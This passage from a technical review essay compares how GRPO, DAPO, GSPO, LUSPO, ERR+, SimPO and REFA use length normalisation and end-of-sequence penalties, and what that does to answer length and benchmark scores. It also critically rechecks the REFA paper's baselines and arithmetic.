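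Two other results fit this account. *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026) reports that wrong answers tended to be longer than correct ones when Qwen3-1.7B-Base was trained with GRPO. Problem difficulty could also explain this gap, since harder problems need more work and the model fails them more often. *RL in Name Only?* (2025) reports that a form of supervised fine-tuning produced longer outputs when it used both correct and wrong answers than when it used only correct ones, as expected if the penalties on wrong answers drive the growth.

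The same weighting was already in use outside GRPO. Liu, Chen and colleagues examined five open-source implementations of PPO and found that all five divided by answer length, although PPO's formula does not. They suspect that programmers carried this over from pretraining, where every block of text has the same length and the division changes only the scale of the loss. The division may have caused some of the growth in answer length that researchers had often taken as a sign that a model was learning to reason.

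### Giving every token the same weight: DAPO

*DAPO* (2025), from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, replaces GRPO's average over each answer with an average over all the tokens in a group, as in the last two columns of the table. Its developers said that GRPO gave each token in good long solutions too little influence, so the model was slow to learn from them. They also said that GRPO penalised long answers full of gibberish or repetition too little, so length grew in an unhealthy way.

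In the DAPO paper, adding the token average to a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model's training raised accuracy on AIME 2024 from 41% to 42%. The paper reports that the main benefits were steadier training and healthier growth in response length. The full recipe reached 50%, so the token average accounts for little of its success.

Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2026) point out in *Balanced Aggregation* that the token average also has a drawback, because it weights the correct and wrong answers in a group by their average lengths. If there are equal numbers of each, and wrong answers average 1,000 tokens and correct ones 500, the penalties for wrong answers have twice the total weight of the encouragement for correct ones. Their alternative averages over the tokens of correct answers and of wrong answers separately, then weights each average by the number of answers in that set. The table gives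 accuracy at the end of training, averaged over six benchmarks.

| Model and training problems | Average over each answer | Average over all tokens | Balanced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, DAPO-17k | 34.5% | 33.6% | 34.2% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, Polaris | 31.7% | 32.9% | 33.2% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, DAPO-17k | 44.8% | 43.6% | 47.0% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, Polaris | 46.1% | 43.5% | 46.4% |

GRPO's original rule finished ahead of the token average in three of the four settings, although the token average peaked higher during training in three. Huang and colleagues attribute the difference between the models to their answers. Qwen2.5-Math-7B's answers varied more in length, which makes equal weight per answer more harmful. Qwen3-1.7B had a larger gap between wrong and correct answers, which makes the token average more harmful.

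Huang and colleagues call the token average biased, while Liu, Chen and colleagues call the average over each answer biased. The two groups use different standards. Liu, Chen and colleagues compare each rule with the policy-gradient formula, which sums over tokens and so gives long answers more total weight. Huang and colleagues want correct and wrong answers to have equal influence. A rule can meet the first standard and still train less stably.

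### Dividing a probability ratio: GSPO

The model usually takes several update steps on each batch of answers, so it soon differs from the version that wrote them. Training corrects for this with the ratio of the current probability to the original one. GRPO uses a ratio for each token. GSPO, or group sequence policy optimization, uses a single ratio for the whole answer and takes its |y|-th root:

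$$s(y) = \left(\frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y \mid x)}\right)^{1/|y|}$$

If every token has become 1% more likely, the ratio without the root is 2.7 for a 100-token answer and about 21,000 for a 1,000-token one. With the root, it is 1.01 for both. According to *Rethinking Importance Sampling in LLM Policy Optimization* (2026), taking the root makes training more stable, but the ratio is no longer an exact correction. *ReSPO* (2026) objects that a short answer and a much longer one can have the same weight even when their total probabilities have changed by very different amounts. GSPO is still used, for example in *Glasseek* (2026), a recipe for training search agents.

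The root also changes the update. The gradient of s contains a factor of 1/|y|, so GSPO's update, which *HISPO* (2026) writes out, has the same division by length as GRPO's:

$$\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G} s(y_i)\,\frac{A_i}{|y_i|}\sum_t \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_{i,t})$$

This factor should affect length similarly in GSPO and GRPO, so it alone cannot explain what Liu, Yin and colleagues (2026) found in *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization*. They trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B-Instruct, a model that also reads images, with both methods and kept everything except the loss the same. Answers became longer with GRPO and steadily shorter with GSPO.

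The proposed explanation is clipping, a safeguard in both methods that stops an update once a ratio has moved far enough in the intended direction. GRPO clips individual tokens, but GSPO clips whole answers, so it discards many more tokens. The limits in this experiment were 0.998 and 1.0025, which left ratios less room to fall than to rise. Training pushes the ratios of wrong answers down and those of correct answers up, so wrong answers reach their limit sooner. Correct answers then dominate the update, and dividing by length favours the short ones among them.

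This explanation is plausible, but Liu, Yin and colleagues don't test it by varying the clipping alone. They do show that the choice of training problems affects answer length. GSPO shortened the model's answers when the model trained on one set of image-based problems, but lengthened them when the researchers added mathematics problems that need more complex reasoning.

Their own method, LUSPO, multiplies each answer's term in the GSPO objective by its length, which cancels the division in the update. They compared the two methods on a pair of text-only models:

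| Model | GSPO: mean tokens | LUSPO: mean tokens | GSPO: AIME 2025 | LUSPO: AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Base | 2,611 | 3,940 | 11.2% | 13.9% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct | 6,757 | 11,014 | 59.2% | 76.3% |

Removing the division by length from GSPO's update made answers 51% and 63% longer, whereas removing it from GRPO's had curbed their growth. The direction of the effect evidently depends on the rest of the method and on the training problems. The LUSPO models were also more accurate, so GSPO's shorter answers may have lacked useful reasoning. That would resemble the harm Gupta and colleagues fear, but the cause would be favouring short correct answers rather than cutting wrong ones short.

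### Dividing a reward: ERR+

Developers can also divide by length in the reward itself. In *ERR+*, Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026) observed that a model's uncertainty about its next token drops more often and more sharply in correct chains of thought than in wrong ones. They give correct answers a bonus based on the sum of these drops, divided by a function of the chain's length because longer chains contain more drops. A second phase of training then rewards answers that are shorter than others to the same problem.

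They compared three divisors on a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model. The figures are averages over five benchmarks.

| Divisor for a chain of T tokens | Accuracy | Mean tokens |
|---|---|---|
| None (before this training) | 63.0% | 6,818 |
| T | 48.6% | 2,063 |
| √T | 53.3% | 3,314 |
| log(T + 1) | 68.4% | 5,450 |

Dividing by length itself shortened the average answer by 70% and lowered accuracy by 14 points. Jiang and colleagues argue that dividing by length holds every chain to the same density of drops, which unfairly penalises hard problems that need long exploration. But GRPO compares only answers to the same problem, so a low bonus shared by every answer to a hard problem would cancel out. The harm more likely comes from ranking correct answers to the same problem against each other. If drops are denser in the short answers, those answers get a larger bonus and the model learns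 to explore less.

This is the clearest case here of division by length shortening answers too much, but the ablation results are puzzling. Jiang and colleagues multiply the bonus by 0.3 and cap it at 0.5. On school mathematics problems, they report total drops of around 280 in chains of roughly 1,600 tokens. Before the cap, that gives a bonus of about 11 when dividing by the logarithm of length and 2 when dividing by the square root. Both would reach the cap, so nearly all correct answers would get the same reward. The large gap between the logarithm and square-root results therefore needs another explanation, unless the researchers rescaled the bonus for this test. The second phase, which rewards brevity directly, may also have contributed to the shortening.

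### Dividing a score and dividing an update

Gupta and colleagues argue that length changes the score that the loss compares. A short rejected answer gives a lower loss than a long one if the short answer's tokens are less predictable on average, as the URSLA conjecture assumes.

Predictability has no such role in GRPO. The program marks both answers wrong, so both get an advantage of −1, as in the earlier example. Length only determines how strongly training lowers the probability of each token, and the effect per token is weaker in the long answer. Liu, Chen and colleagues therefore don't need the URSLA conjecture for their argument, and they predict the opposite effect, that wrong answers get longer.

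GRPO's incentive can also affect length more directly than training on stored answers does, because the model keeps writing new answers during training. If long wrong answers are penalised less per token, the model can produce more of them. The length of a stored rejected answer is fixed, even if shortening it would lower the loss.

Dividing a score by length also divides the update by length, because the gradient of an average is the average of the gradients. SimPO's token weights therefore contain the same 1/|y| factor as GRPO's. If developers trained SimPO on a model's own answers, this weighting would tend to favour longer bad answers, which would work against the shortcut that Gupta and colleagues describe. Dividing the update does not require dividing the score, since GRPO divides its update by length without comparing length-normalised scores.

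| Method | What it divides by length | Incentive for bad answers | Incentive for good answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimPO, in Gupta and colleagues' argument | The score that the loss compares | Shorter, if their endings are predictable | Longer, under the same condition |
| GRPO | Each answer's contribution to the update | Longer | Shorter |
| GSPO | The logarithm of the probability ratio, and so the update | Longer, but clipping may remove much of this | Shorter |
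| ERR+ with divisor T | A bonus for correct answers | None directly | Shorter, if drops are denser in short answers |

"Length normalisation" can refer to any of these operations, so evidence about one is of little use in judging another. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) uses the term for replacing the sum with the average in DPO, which divides a score. Even within reinforcement learning, the operations are easy to confuse. The handbook *What Broke & Why* (2026) attributes the bias that Dr. GRPO removes to averaging over all tokens. It advises developers whose models give longer and longer answers to average within each answer first, but that is GRPO's original rule, which Liu, Chen and colleagues identified as the source of the bias.

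## Does controlling the end-of-sequence token fix the problem?

REFA keeps the average log-probability and adds a penalty on the EOS token, so stopping early raises the training loss. Gupta and colleagues report that a stronger penalty makes answers longer and that REFA models beat SimPO models on most benchmarks. The effect on length is believable, but the lead over SimPO is harder to interpret because the training data differed. Neither result shows whether fewer answers stop before they are complete.

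### Comparing groups of answers

SimPO compares one chosen answer with one rejected answer. REFA uses all the scored answers to a prompt, of which UltraFeedback has four, and splits them at their mean reward. If the rewards are 8, 7, 3 and 2, the mean is 5, so the first two answers form the positive set Y⁺ and the other two the negative set Y⁻. An answer exactly at the mean counts as negative. Each answer's score is its average log-probability times β, and the loss compares the two sets:

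$$\mathcal{L} = -\log\frac{P^+}{P^+ + \gamma P^-}, \qquad P^{\pm} = \sum_{y \in Y^{\pm}} e^{\beta\,\bar\ell_\theta(y)}$$

Gupta and colleagues arrived at this form by removing the reference model from InfoNCA, which gives every answer a target probability based on its reward. Without a reference model, InfoNCA's loss can raise the probability of poor answers, because their targets are above zero. It also makes good answers compete with each other. REFA's loss depends only on the total for each set.

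The weight γ on the negative set does the same job as SimPO's target margin. With one answer in each set, the loss becomes

$$-\log\sigma\big(\beta\,\bar\ell_\theta(y_w) - \beta\,\bar\ell_\theta(y_l) - \log\gamma\big)$$

which is SimPO with a margin of log γ. On Mistral-7B Base, REFA's LC win rate peaked at γ = 3, equivalent to a margin of 1.1, which is inside the range that Meng and colleagues recommend for SimPO. Apart from the EOS penalty, then, REFA is SimPO extended to several answers.

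The extension has side effects. Within each set, the loss acts most strongly on the answers the model already finds most predictable. With β at 10, a good answer with an average log-probability of −0.4 gets 7.4 times the weight of an equally good one at −0.6. If long answers are more predictable per token, as in the URSLA conjecture, this weighting favours learning from them.

A weighted variant, W-REFA, adds βα(r − r̄) to each score, where r is the answer's reward and r̄ is the mean. Gupta and colleagues want outstanding answers to count for more and terrible ones to be penalised more heavily. The added term does make outstanding answers count for more, but it is negative for bad answers. This shrinks their share of P⁻, so the loss pushes the worst answers down less than the mediocre ones. Squaring the deviation, which they found often worked best, corrects the sign. They set α to 0.01 for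 the base models, so the unsquared term lowers the weight of an answer three points below the mean by only about 9% on Mistral-7B and 11% on Llama-3-8B.

### The penalty on stopping

The targeted regulariser is the part of REFA meant to block the shortcut:

$$\mathcal{R}_{\text{target}} = \lambda \sum_{y \in Y^+ \cup Y^-} P_\theta(\text{EOS at } |y|)\cdot \max\big(0,\ L_{\max} - |y|\big)$$

L_max is the length of the longest answer to the same prompt, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Each answer's penalty is λ times the number of tokens by which it is shorter than L_max, times the probability that the model would produce the EOS token where the answer ends. The longest answer therefore has no penalty. With λ at 5 × 10⁻⁵, a gap of 300 tokens and an EOS probability of 0.9, the penalty is 0.0135.

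That looks negligible beside a contrastive loss that starts at 1.10 when γ is 2 and all the scores are equal. But the whole penalty falls on one token, while the contrastive loss spreads its effect over every token in the answer. The fairer comparison is between the pushes that each term exerts on the EOS token's log-probability. For the regulariser, the push is again 0.0135. For the contrastive loss, with two equally scored answers in each set, it is

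$$\frac{\beta}{|y|}\cdot\frac{\gamma}{2(1+\gamma)}$$

The table applies this to a 100-token answer whose longest rival has 400 tokens, using the settings that Gupta and colleagues chose for unweighted REFA on each model. The last column gives unweighted REFA's lead over the SimPO figure they quote.

| Model | λ | Push from contrastive loss | Push from regulariser | Regulariser relative to contrastive loss | Lead over SimPO, LC win rate |
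|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B Base | 5 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.0100 | 0.0135 | 135% | 1.3 points |
| Llama-3-8B Base | 2 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.0133 | 0.0054 | 41% | 3.6 points |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 1 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.0100 | 0.0027 | 27% | 0.4 points |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 1 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.0400 | 0.0027 | 7% | 5.0 points |

REFA's largest lead is on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, where the regulariser is weakest relative to the rest of the loss. The calculation describes the start of training, and the regulariser's share grows as the model learns to rank the answers and the contrastive push shrinks. But a term this small is still unlikely to explain most of the five-point gain.

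On Mistral-7B Base the regulariser is strong enough to matter, but its distinctive effect is on good short answers. When the 100-token answer is the rejected one, the contrastive loss already discourages stopping at its end, with a push of −0.01, and the regulariser adds to that. When the short answer is the chosen one, the contrastive loss encourages stopping there, and the regulariser more than cancels this, leaving a net push of −0.0035. This could still be useful, because averaging gives the EOS tokens of short chosen answers a large weight and the regulariser offsets some of it. But Gupta and colleagues set out to correct a different fault, in which the model cuts bad answers short.

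The regulariser also has no term for stopping partway through a stored answer, which is where premature truncation would occur. It can discourage such stopping only indirectly, if making the model less likely to stop at the end of one text also makes it less likely to stop elsewhere. In iterative training the effect is more direct, because a truncated answer can be one of the five samples, and the regulariser then penalises its ending. If all five are truncated, though, the target is only as long as the longest of them.

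The target measures length rather than completeness. Suppose one answer to a question about Australia's capital is "Canberra" and another is a 300-token essay. Training penalises the model for stopping after "Canberra", even if raters preferred that answer and the essay was padding.

It isn't entirely clear which penalty produced the published scores. In the main text of the paper's February 2025 version, Gupta and colleagues describe the EOS term only in general language. The November version introduces the length gap, but its appendix still contains a simpler penalty, λ times the EOS probability with no gap. The best AlpacaEval 2 scores for both base models are identical in the two versions. With the simpler penalty, a λ of 5 × 10⁻⁵ would add less than 0.00005 to the loss per answer, which is surely too little to lengthen answers noticeably, so the penalty with the gap seems more likely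 to have produced the scores.

### Shorter answers and token budgets

Gupta and colleagues offer two other regularisers for developers who want to control length for its own sake. The budget-independent one makes answers shorter:

$$\mathcal{R}_{\text{indep}} = -\lambda \sum_{y \in Y^+ \cup Y^-} \log P_\theta(\text{EOS at } |y|)$$

Minimising it raises the probability of stopping where each stored answer stopped, whether that answer was good or bad. They tested it on Llama-3-8B-Instruct with part of UltraFeedback's prompts and answers from the model itself. As λ increased, answers to AlpacaEval 2 became steadily shorter. The LC win rate first rose, peaked at a λ of about 0.1, and then fell. (A passage in the appendix describes the same results as an increase in length, but the formula and the plots' captions agree that answers got shorter.)

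This result doesn't fit the truncation argument well. The experiment starts from a normalised loss with no EOS term, so if the argument is right, the model should already be stopping too soon. Yet adding a term that encourages it to stop more readily improved its LC win rate. The LC correction is lenient towards short answers, so the gain could mask some truncation. But if unfinished answers had been this model's main weakness, the term should have made it worse from the outset.

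The budgeted regulariser aims for a particular length b:

$$\mathcal{R}_{\text{budgeted}} = \lambda\left(\frac{1}{b}\sum_{t=1}^{b-1} P_\theta(\text{EOS at } t) - \frac{1}{|y|-b}\sum_{t=b+1}^{|y|} P_\theta(\text{EOS at } t)\right)$$

The first sum penalises the probability of stopping before the budget, and the second rewards the probability of stopping after it. Gupta and colleagues tried budgets of 128, 256, 384 and 512 tokens, with λ at 0, 10, 20 and 50. As λ rose, the average length moved towards the budget and the distribution of lengths narrowed around it. For every budget, a moderate λ gave the best LC win rate, while strict enforcement lowered quality.

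These experiments are good evidence that training can control length through the EOS token, but they also show that this control has little to do with whether the answer is finished. In a stored answer of 400 tokens, a budget of 128 rewards stopping at any of the 272 later positions, even if the answer is incomplete. At a sentence end where the answer is incomplete and EOS has probability 0.2, the regulariser with λ at 20 raises the EOS logit by about 0.012. With the settings for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, learning from a good answer that continues past this point lowers the same logit by about 0.002. A tight budget would therefore teach the model to truncate, which is acceptable only if the developer has decided that the budget matters more than the content.

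Budgets that are too long cause the opposite problem. Gupta and colleagues concede that when a prompt calls for a reply shorter than b, a high λ may push the model past the natural end of its answer. Response lengths in UltraFeedback vary widely on both sides of the budgets they tested, which they suggest is why some of the length distributions had two peaks. They propose budgets that adapt to the prompt. The targeted regulariser does adapt, but only to the longest answer available.

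### Scores in the three kinds of training

Gupta and colleagues tested REFA off-policy, on-policy and over several rounds. The first table covers the single-round runs. They did not report W-REFA results for the two Instruct models.

| Model and training | Method | LC win rate | Raw win rate | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B Base, off-policy | SimPO | 21.5% | 20.8% | 16.6% |
| | REFA | 22.8% | 20.4% | 15.7% |
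| | W-REFA | 24.6% | 23.0% | 16.6% |
| Llama-3-8B Base, off-policy | SimPO | 22.0% | 20.3% | 23.4% |
| | REFA | 25.6% | 23.1% | 25.4% |
| | W-REFA | 26.6% | 24.2% | 23.7% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct, on-policy | SimPO | 32.1% | 34.8% | 21.0% |
| | REFA | 32.5% | 34.6% | 25.9% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on-policy | SimPO | 44.7% | 40.5% | 33.8% |
| | REFA | 49.7% | 50.7% | 44.7% |

On AlpacaEval 2, unweighted REFA and SimPO score nearly the same on the two Mistral models, while REFA shows clear gains on the Llama models. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, Gupta and colleagues describe the five-point lead in LC win rate as well over two standard errors. The standard errors of the two scores are 1.4 and 1.58, which combine to 2.1, so the lead is about 2.3 standard errors. That is probably not chance, but these errors reflect only the limited number of test instructions, not the variation between training runs.

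The iterative runs produced the highest scores. Gupta and colleagues compare them with SPPO, an earlier method that also trains a model on its own answers in rounds. These are the results for Llama-3-8B-Instruct:

| Round | SPPO: LC win rate | SPPO: raw win rate | REFA: LC win rate | REFA: raw win rate | REFA: Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31.73% | 31.74% | 37.42% | 38.72% | 34.1% |
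| 2 | 35.15% | 35.98% | 47.88% | 50.83% | 42.2% |
| 3 | 38.78% | 39.85% | 52.17% | 60.29% | 52.7% |

Three rounds raised the length-controlled win rate by only 2.5 points over the single on-policy run, but the raw win rate by 9.6, so most of the extra benefit disappears once the benchmark corrects for length. On MT-Bench, SPPO and REFA both scored about 8.2 out of 10. Mistral-7B-Instruct also reached its highest AlpacaEval 2 scores in the third round, 34.87% length-controlled and 40.85% raw, but its Arena-Hard win rate fell from 26.8% to 23.8% after the second round. If its answers were still getting longer, the extra text wasn't helping with technical questions.

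Penalising the EOS token isn't enough to get a good result, and one variant suggests that the form of the loss matters more. REFA-InfoNCA keeps the targets for individual answers but uses the same average log-probabilities and λ. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct it reached an LC win rate of 42.8%, about seven points below unweighted REFA and two below SimPO. Another variant, which contrasts the single best answer with all the others, did as well as unweighted REFA on that model and slightly better on Mistral-7B-Instruct.

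### Unequal baselines

For these comparisons, Gupta and colleagues copied the scores for SimPO, DPO and SPPO from earlier papers instead of retraining the models. Those papers used training data with different labels. In the on-policy runs, REFA learned from answers scored by an 8-billion-parameter reward model, Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, while the SimPO models learned from the rankings of a much smaller model.

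We can estimate how much that matters because Meng and colleagues later repeated their Llama-3-8B-Instruct experiment with a stronger reward model.

| Training of Llama-3-8B-Instruct | LC win rate | Raw win rate | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimPO, small ranking model | 44.7% | 40.5% | 33.8% |
| SimPO, stronger reward model | 53.7% | 47.5% | 36.5% |
| REFA, one round | 49.7% | 50.7% | 44.7% |
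| REFA, three rounds | 52.2% | 60.3% | 52.7% |

Better labels alone raised SimPO's LC win rate by nine points, almost twice REFA's reported lead. After one round with those labels, SimPO also has a higher LC win rate than REFA has after three. REFA keeps a large advantage in raw win rate and on Arena-Hard, neither of which corrects for length. Its answers may be more thorough, or the judges may be favouring longer answers. The two stronger reward models differ, so even this comparison isn't like for like, but it is much closer to that than Gupta and colleagues' comparison.

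Off-policy training is a fairer test because both methods learned from UltraFeedback's existing answers, but REFA had access to all four answers and their scores, while SimPO used one pair per prompt. An earlier version of the paper compares REFA with a SimPO score that is not in Meng and colleagues' results, so the score may come from a new run. In that comparison, SimPO had an LC win rate of 20.01% and REFA had 21.62%. The gap is 1.6 points, compared with 3.1 between W-REFA and the copied SimPO figure for Mistral-7B Base.

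Copying also introduced an error in the table of confidence intervals, which swaps the Arena-Hard win rates of DPO and SimPO for Mistral-7B-Instruct. The main results give 16.3% for DPO and 21.0% for SimPO, as Meng and colleagues do. The error doesn't change the conclusion drawn from the confidence intervals, because the best REFA variant's interval, 24.6% to 28.1%, lies above both win rates.

The larger difficulty is that comparing REFA with SimPO does not isolate the effect of the EOS regulariser, because the two methods also differ in the number of answers and the way the loss combines them. Adding only the regulariser to SimPO would show what it contributes. For a pair of answers, that is the same as running REFA with one answer in each set, so it would need no new method.

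### What the test of regulariser strength shows

In one experiment, Gupta and colleagues varied the regulariser by itself. They trained Mistral-7B Base with several values of λ and measured average length, LC win rate and raw win rate on AlpacaEval 2. Answers became longer as λ rose, and both win rates improved up to a moderate setting, with the best balance at about 5 × 10⁻⁵. This is the most direct evidence for the EOS penalty, and it comes from the model on which the penalty is strong relative to the contrastive loss.

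This pattern would appear if the penalty restored steps lost to truncation, making answers longer and better until the model began to pad. It would also appear if every answer had been complete from the start and the judge liked more detail. Mistral-7B Base had plenty of room to elaborate, because its answers before preference training were very short, about half the length of the other Mistral model's. The LC correction doesn't rule out this second explanation, because Dubois and colleagues found that asking a model for more detail can still raise its LC win rate.

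The two explanations imply different results for prompts that need only a brief reply. If the penalty repairs unfinished answers, it should leave one-word answers unchanged, but if it merely discourages stopping, it should lengthen them, much as REFA's sample email continued after its sign-off. Researchers could run the models from this experiment on these prompts and on ones that need longer replies, then plot the share of answers that omit a requested part against λ. If omissions fell without a matching increase in the length of replies that were already complete, that would support REFA's claim.

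Repeating the test on a second model would also help. Llama-3-8B-Instruct is the obvious choice because it produced the best scores and because the budget-independent regulariser improved it by shortening its answers. If penalising EOS and encouraging EOS both raise the same model's LC win rate, the metric probably reflects something other than completeness.

### Publication and related methods

A list of conference papers on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models and datasets, includes REFA under COLM 2025, a language modelling conference. The title listed there, *REFA: Reference Free Alignment with Fine-Grained Length Control*, emphasises length control, which the experiments support best. Acceptance means that reviewers found the work worth publishing, not that anyone has replicated the results. All the scores above come from the team that designed the method.

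Later averaged losses such as SimPER and RMiPO have changed the score or the margin, but not how the EOS token is treated. The later method most similar to REFA's penalty is TD-DPO, which Lai and colleagues used for therapy dialogues. TD-DPO probably makes the model more likely to stop, whereas REFA's penalty makes it less likely to, but both work by making the upward and downward pushes on the EOS token's probability unequal.

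A simpler repair would be to balance the upward and downward pushes on the EOS token. SimPO gives EOS more weight in a short answer than in a long one only because it divides by length. Developers could take EOS out of the average and give it the same fixed weight in both answers. The two pushes would then be equal initially, as in DPO, without a target length or any assumption that longer is better. This would address the imbalance that averaging creates, but it would not stop probability from drifting to EOS at sentence ends inside an answer, and it would need testing before use.

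Any method that controls the end-of-sequence token has to cover every token that can end an answer. If the model normally finishes with the end-of-turn token, penalising the end-of-document token won't change when it stops, and may only shift probability from one token to the other. REFA's regularisers could use the summed probability of all the ending tokens, as Yang and colleagues did in distillation.
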